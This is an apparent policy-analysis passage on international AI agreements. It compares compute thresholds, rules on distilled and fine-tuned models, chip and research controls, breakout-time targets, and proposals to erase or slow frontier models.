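*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and set no threshold. The other four, all from 2025, are the draft by Scher and colleagues, the "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

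| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP a second, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP a second, licence above 10^18 |

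The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Two are set at 10^27 FLOP, above the largest training run with a published estimate, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. Under those two proposals, a government could refuse to license a run of Grok 4's size, but the prohibition would not apply to it.

The limits on speed are more restrictive than they look. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP a second is the peak speed of about 10,000 H100 chips, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take at least 579 days under it. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, and the same run would take at least 58 days. Dividing the work doesn't avoid a limit on speed, since ten short runs on the same chips take as long as one long run. But the limit does nothing about a teacher that finished training before the agreement.

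Miotti and colleagues come closest to covering reused models, because they would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of how many FLOP it uses. Someone would have to determine whether a modification increased capabilities, so the rule amounts to a capability test.

### The remedies of Pistillo and Villalobos

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote for regulators who use thresholds to decide which developers must report and evaluate their models. Their remedies would work much the same way in a treaty, although being wrongly barred from training is a heavier burden than having to file a report.

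Two remedies have been proposed for student models. A regulator could cover every student of a teacher that exceeds the threshold, regardless of the FLOP used to train the student. This is a simpler form of the lineage rule, because the regulator only has to establish whether any teacher exceeded the threshold. The other remedy divides the threshold by about ten when a developer has used distillation or a similar technique. That would lower the American threshold at the time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and the European one from 10^25 to 10^24.

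One proposal is to halve the compute threshold for grown models, to 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, to account for savings of 20% to 76%. A regulator who wants to allow for the largest saving could cut it to about a fifth instead. But a developer can get nearly the whole benefit by training a small seed at the start of a run, so the lower threshold adjusts for a better training method. It would be strange to lower the limit for growth but not for other improvements that save as much.

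For fine-tuning, they propose to count the extra FLOP only when they exceed 15% of the original training. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls with the 0.15 power of its training compute. They take a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that a regulator could be confident about:

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

A 2% fall takes 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. This threshold is meant to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which thousands of small developers do and which typically uses less than 1% of the original compute.

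Under a treaty with a 10^24 FLOP limit, the tenfold reduction would lower the threshold for student models to 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos argued that their remedies were enforceable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. They also counted hundreds of models above 10^23, so the same remedy would take much more work to enforce under a treaty. Compliance would also be harder to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten find that unaided detection of data centres works fairly well down to about 10,000 H100 chips and gets much worse below that. A run of 10^23 FLOP needs only about 12 days on 100 such chips, so inspectors would have to rely on records and on monitoring at declared sites.

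### One saving does not fit every task

A fixed divisor assumes that reuse always saves about the same amount of compute, but the savings vary widely in the evidence that Pistillo and Villalobos collected for the factor of ten. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. In another, MiniMA, which was distilled from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, used 50 times less compute. Some of their other examples compare parameter counts rather than compute, and they assume that ten times smaller means ten times less compute. They acknowledge that none of these experiments was designed to measure compute savings.

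The R1 students showed the same spread within a single model family, with far larger savings in mathematics than in science. A divisor based on the savings in mathematics would prohibit many models that are weak at everything else. Since a rebuild needs broad ability, the several-fold saving that Epoch AI estimated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* is a better basis for the divisor.

More fundamentally, the same number of FLOP adds different amounts of capability at different stages of training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest MATH problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The same compute used for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Under the 15% rule, a regulator would not have counted the reasoning training. The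 rule is based on a scaling law for pretraining and fails for the kind of training that has recently mattered most.

Some of the compute behind a model falls outside both pretraining and post-training. Developers train separate reward models to score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI points out that current rules don't count them. A lineage rule could include reward models because their outputs shape the final model. But the same reasoning would also cover the small classifier that chose which web pages to train on, and few people would want to prohibit a model because of that classifier.

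### Proving a lineage

A model's weights do not record which teacher models it learned from, so an inspector would need the training records, which the developer keeps. The approval procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues would supply good records for new runs above 10^22 FLOP, since inspectors could see all the data. The evidence would be much poorer for models that already exist. Anthropic could attribute millions of exchanges to three Chinese companies because it ran the teacher and could examine its own logs, but an outside inspector would have neither the teacher nor the logs.

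A lineage rule also needs to ignore accidental learning from over-cap models. Nearly every new model has learned something from one, because web text collected in the last few years includes a great deal of writing by language models. Ignoring any teacher that supplied less than, say, 1% of the training tokens would also exempt R1's students, since the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used are only about 0.04% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run. Any allowance wide enough for stray web text would have the same flaw. Drafters would have to cover any developer who deliberately collected a teacher's outputs to train on, and purpose is harder to prove than quantity.

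Regulating organisations instead of models would avoid some of this. Epoch AI mentions the option because a regulator could then count all of a company's training together, without assigning each teacher and data set to a particular model. It would not help when the teacher belongs to another organisation.

### Open models without an accountable owner

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many with openly released weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those, so they aim only to prevent large modifications. The original developers cannot find out who trains on their models' outputs. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, one popular site for sharing models listed over a million at the end of 2024, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

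Placing the duty on whoever trains the next model is more promising. Under a treaty, governments would take on this duty, because each party promises not to permit prohibited runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. It would then no longer matter who released the teacher, but the government would still have to find the run. Sixteen H100 chips can complete a distillation run of a few times 10^20 FLOP in less than a day. Rules about open teachers would therefore bind companies that keep records and expect inspections, but would have much less effect on small developers.

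### What capability tests can miss

Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability test, which would avoid all these questions about ancestry. They chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a test afterwards comes too late if the model is dangerous. Developers also allocate FLOP before a run begins, and auditors can check them later. In the draft, the technical body uses tests to judge when it should lower the thresholds.

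A test also gives only a lower bound on what a model could do after more training. GPT-4o would have stayed under a capability limit that o1 exceeded, and the difference between them was a small amount of reinforcement learning. Models distilled from R1 also improved with further reinforcement learning. A model newly grown from a smaller one performs like the smaller one until its developer trains it further. Testers could partly correct for this by post-training each model up to the agreed limit before testing it, at some expense.

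They would also have to specify how much computation and which tools the model may use for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each request improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that the gain is larger in mathematics and programming. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting this computation towards the threshold, but concede that doing so would be difficult to enforce.

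Tests also measure what a model can do by itself, but the concern in a rebuild is how much it helps to make a better one. A 1-billion-parameter model that rewrote training text for larger student models gave most of the benefit of much larger rewriters, yet it would be permitted under any capability test that a treaty might plausibly include.

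## Limits on chips, research and permitted models that would lengthen a rebuild

Any cap on models will let through some that would help a rebuild, such as the 1-billion-parameter rewriter. Most proposals therefore also limit the other things a rebuild needs, mainly chips and better training methods. The proposals differ on what to do with the models themselves. Scher and colleagues would let existing models run and control nearly everything else. A proposal from September 2026 would set the cap by how long a rebuild would take, and erase models that make it too short. The AI Futures Project would leave every model in place and slow the development of new ones.

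### Controlling chips while existing models run

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing. The chips could keep running existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require connections that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. If inspectors could not verify how a facility used its chips, the owner would have to switch them off.

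The United States and China could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that states could replace old chips but not stockpile enough for a quick breakout. Such a limit could matter more than any rule about permitted models, because growth in the number of chips considerably shortens the response window in Gan's model of a pause.

Scher and colleagues concede that existing chips may make breakout time too short. By the earlier estimates, a state with 100,000 chips could rebuild in about ten months, compared with a decade or more if the chips and the industry that makes them were gone. Scher and colleagues decided against scrapping the chips because the world would lose the services that run on them. They think inspections would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the agreement, using military action as a last resort.

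They also mention intermediate options, such as American and Chinese officials installing switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, or manufacturers making chips that stop working unless several states keep approving them. A state that left the agreement would then have to wait for new chips. This would lengthen the ten-month rebuild to about 14 months if replacements took four months, or 22 months if they took a year. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a competent government would take two to five years to develop, and they think fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two.

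### Restricting research

Limits on training become weaker every year that research continues. On the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft leaves uninspected, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would take 2,500 years. If better methods cut the FLOP needed by a factor of three each year, then after five years of progress the same chips could reach the same capability in about ten years, and after seven years of progress in little more than one. Eventually ordinary computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

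Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself.

Their draft therefore restricts research on four subjects: training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper, methods for training across unmonitored sites, chip manufacturing, and the design of better AI chips. A division of the coalition's technical body would decide which of this work states must monitor and which they must prohibit. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

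The draft's main tool for controlling synthetic data is its list of approved techniques for larger runs. The technical body could keep a new method of generating data off the list, but it would have less control over research on such methods, because experiments that compare rewriters are far too small to require reporting. The research ban covers methods that would dramatically reduce the cost of training, but researchers often can't tell whether a method will do so until they try it.

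Enforcement would depend mostly on tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They propose interviews, checks on where former researchers now work, auditors inside high-risk organisations and protection for whistleblowers. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

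Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not admit inspectors to classified programmes. AI that can do the research itself would be a bigger problem, because restricting a few thousand people would then achieve much less. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to the research. METR's later estimate that Anthropic had doubled its speed, largely with its own AI, casts doubt on that for the strongest models of 2026.

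### Breakout time as a design target

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. The September 2026 proposal applies this idea to AI. Regulators would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, and would set the limits so that this took two to three years. The author counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help people attack with biological weapons. The target includes a wide margin for error because a deal designed for three years might give only one, which the author thinks is about the least time governments need to react.

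A stricter limit on models would compensate for a looser limit on chips, and vice versa. In the author's example, a pause that permitted OpenAI's GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that permitted Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

The earlier estimates can turn a target of this kind into a limit on chips. They put data, experiments and post-training at 157 days, which leaves the rest of the target for a pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 14.6 million chip-days. For a state whose chips are already installed:

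maximum number of chips = (1 − saving) × 14.6 million / (target in days − 157)

| Target | No saving from permitted models | 20% saved | 76% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 70,000 | 56,000 | 17,000 |
| Two years | 25,500 | 20,400 | 6,100 |
| Three years | 15,600 | 12,500 | 3,700 |

These chip limits are for a whole country, yet Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle alone has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. A two-year target would therefore leave far too few chips for today's AI services, unless inspectors could reliably restrict the chips to inference. Without limits on research, the chip limits would also have to fall about threefold every year. They are based on rebuilding to a level that developers have already reached, and reaching a new one would probably take longer.

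Under the proposal, the limits would change with events. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order states to delete their best permitted model and return to the previous one. If somebody released the weights of a model above the permitted level, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains part of the necessary procedure. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the limits on research. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approve them. Deleting models is harder on users than changing these limits, since a business could lose a model it relies on because of a leak in another country.

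### Does progress speed itself up?

The case for permitting only weaker models rests on the claim that better models speed up the research that follows. If so, getting from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. For example, if the earlier stretch takes 12 months and the later one takes six, a state starting at 60% needs 18 months. A state starting at 80% has half as far to go but needs only six months, a third of the time.

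Uranium seems simpler in this respect, because each pound takes the same amount of work. But the level of enrichment has a similar effect, since uranium enriched to 20% has already had about nine tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade.

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI speeds up AI research, but it shortens a breakout by less because it doesn't speed up the training run. New improvements may also get harder to find. There is no agreed scale for how close a model is to improving itself, so the same progress could look steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

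The claim is most plausible for capabilities nobody has reached, because a state would need new ideas to reach them. A state rebuilding a model it once had can reuse its old recipe, and would spend more of its time waiting for chips and for training runs to finish.

If progress speeds itself up, deleting only the newest models adds the least time to a rebuild. In the example, lowering the limit from 80% to 60% adds 12 months. If the pattern held, lowering it to 40% would add another 24.

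### Erasing the strongest models

The author's instinct is that states should erase at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Going much further back would be difficult because open models are, by the author's estimate, six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Erasing every closed model would thus set developers back by about that much. The author also thinks AI may be only one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace. Adding these estimates gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, so even erasing every closed model might not meet the two-year minimum. Developers would probably also repeat the work faster the second time.

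Erasure would still deprive everyone of the best teacher models. The author considers distillation a quick, cheap way for competitors to get within one or two generations of the frontier.

Barnett argues that it would be hard to prove to a rival that a model's weights had been erased, partly because ordinary training puts copies of them on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. He doubts that even tamper-proof logs would be enough proof. He concludes that it would be far easier never to train a dangerous model. If somebody did, inspectors should at least monitor what its developer ran afterwards.

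### Slowing the frontier with every model in place

The proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 are for the United States alone, but the group thinks broadly similar rules would suit an international agreement. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Another option is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. The group's ideal is a limit on risk, around 1% a month in its example, with independent assessors inside each company.

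The 5% share would restrict pretraining much more than distillation. A company with 700,000 H100-equivalents could use 35,000 of them, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy those for about 14 months. The same chips could make one pass over the data that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its 32-billion-parameter student in about a minute. Reinforcement learning needs more computation than distillation, because the model has to generate many attempts, but less than pretraining.

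The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and auditors with the access of a senior employee would enforce the ban. Otherwise, a company could pay a customer to generate synthetic data or practise tasks for reinforcement learning, then buy back the graded results, and that work would count towards the 70%. The ban would still allow a company to distil its own models within its 5%.

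The nine-month rule might lengthen a rebuild. If writing training data counts as AI research, every teacher model would have to be at least nine months old, a much stricter limit than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested. The AI Futures Project lets auditors decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

Slowing American companies would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it relies heavily on American models and methods. That is twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimate.

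These measures don't lengthen a rebuild, because nobody gives up a model. They delay the next level of capability for as long as everyone complies, and a state that stopped complying would still have its frontier models and all its chips. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave so much computing power unused for development that AI would advance very fast if the agreement collapsed. Its international plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which states would lose computing power built during the deal if the deal broke down.

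An agreement with a fixed end date has a similar weakness. Finke recommends a first term of five years but notes that developers who did not expect a renewal could use the time before expiry to prepare. Synthetic data would be one of the easier things to prepare.

### What restricting permitted models would cost

A treaty could ban small models as well. By the earlier estimates, that would add between one and four months to a rebuild on 100,000 chips, though the upper figure assumes an implausibly large saving. People would also lose the AI services they use. Barnett expects that loss to grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, and he lists this dependence as one way governments could lose the option of restraint altogether. Banning models that people already rely on would make an agreement harder to sign and to keep.

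A narrower rule would ban only models that a state could not quickly retrain, mainly those distilled from deleted frontier models. DeepSeek's comparison of the same model trained with and without R1's answers suggests that users would lose some quality, especially in mathematical reasoning, but would still have a useful model.

Neither rule would reach the open models already in circulation. The largest take up about a terabyte, so they could run on 16 H100 chips, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory and would make a cluster too small for inspection under Scher and colleagues' draft. A student model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision, which fits on one H100. Compressing its weights to a quarter of that size would reduce this to 16 gigabytes, and many gaming computers could then run it.

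According to Barnett, if running a model were itself dangerous, it would not be enough to check that chips were not training. Inspectors would also have to look for prohibited work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that the chips ran only approved models. Governments would have to control even small clusters if those could run the dangerous model. Barnett thinks containment might then be prohibitively difficult, and could be effectively impossible if the weights were public and the model fitted on an unmonitored cluster.

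A small model that wrote good training data might count as dangerous under his definition, but writing that data is the same kind of computation as answering a customer. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the text or find out who received it, which would expose private messages and business documents. Checking only which models the chips run is less intrusive, but an approved model can still write training data.

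Barnett recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres, which would leave fewer places to inspect. This would not help control a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, which needs about 2 gigabytes of memory and can run on an ordinary laptop. To remove it, governments would have to search the personal computers that Scher and colleagues want to leave alone.
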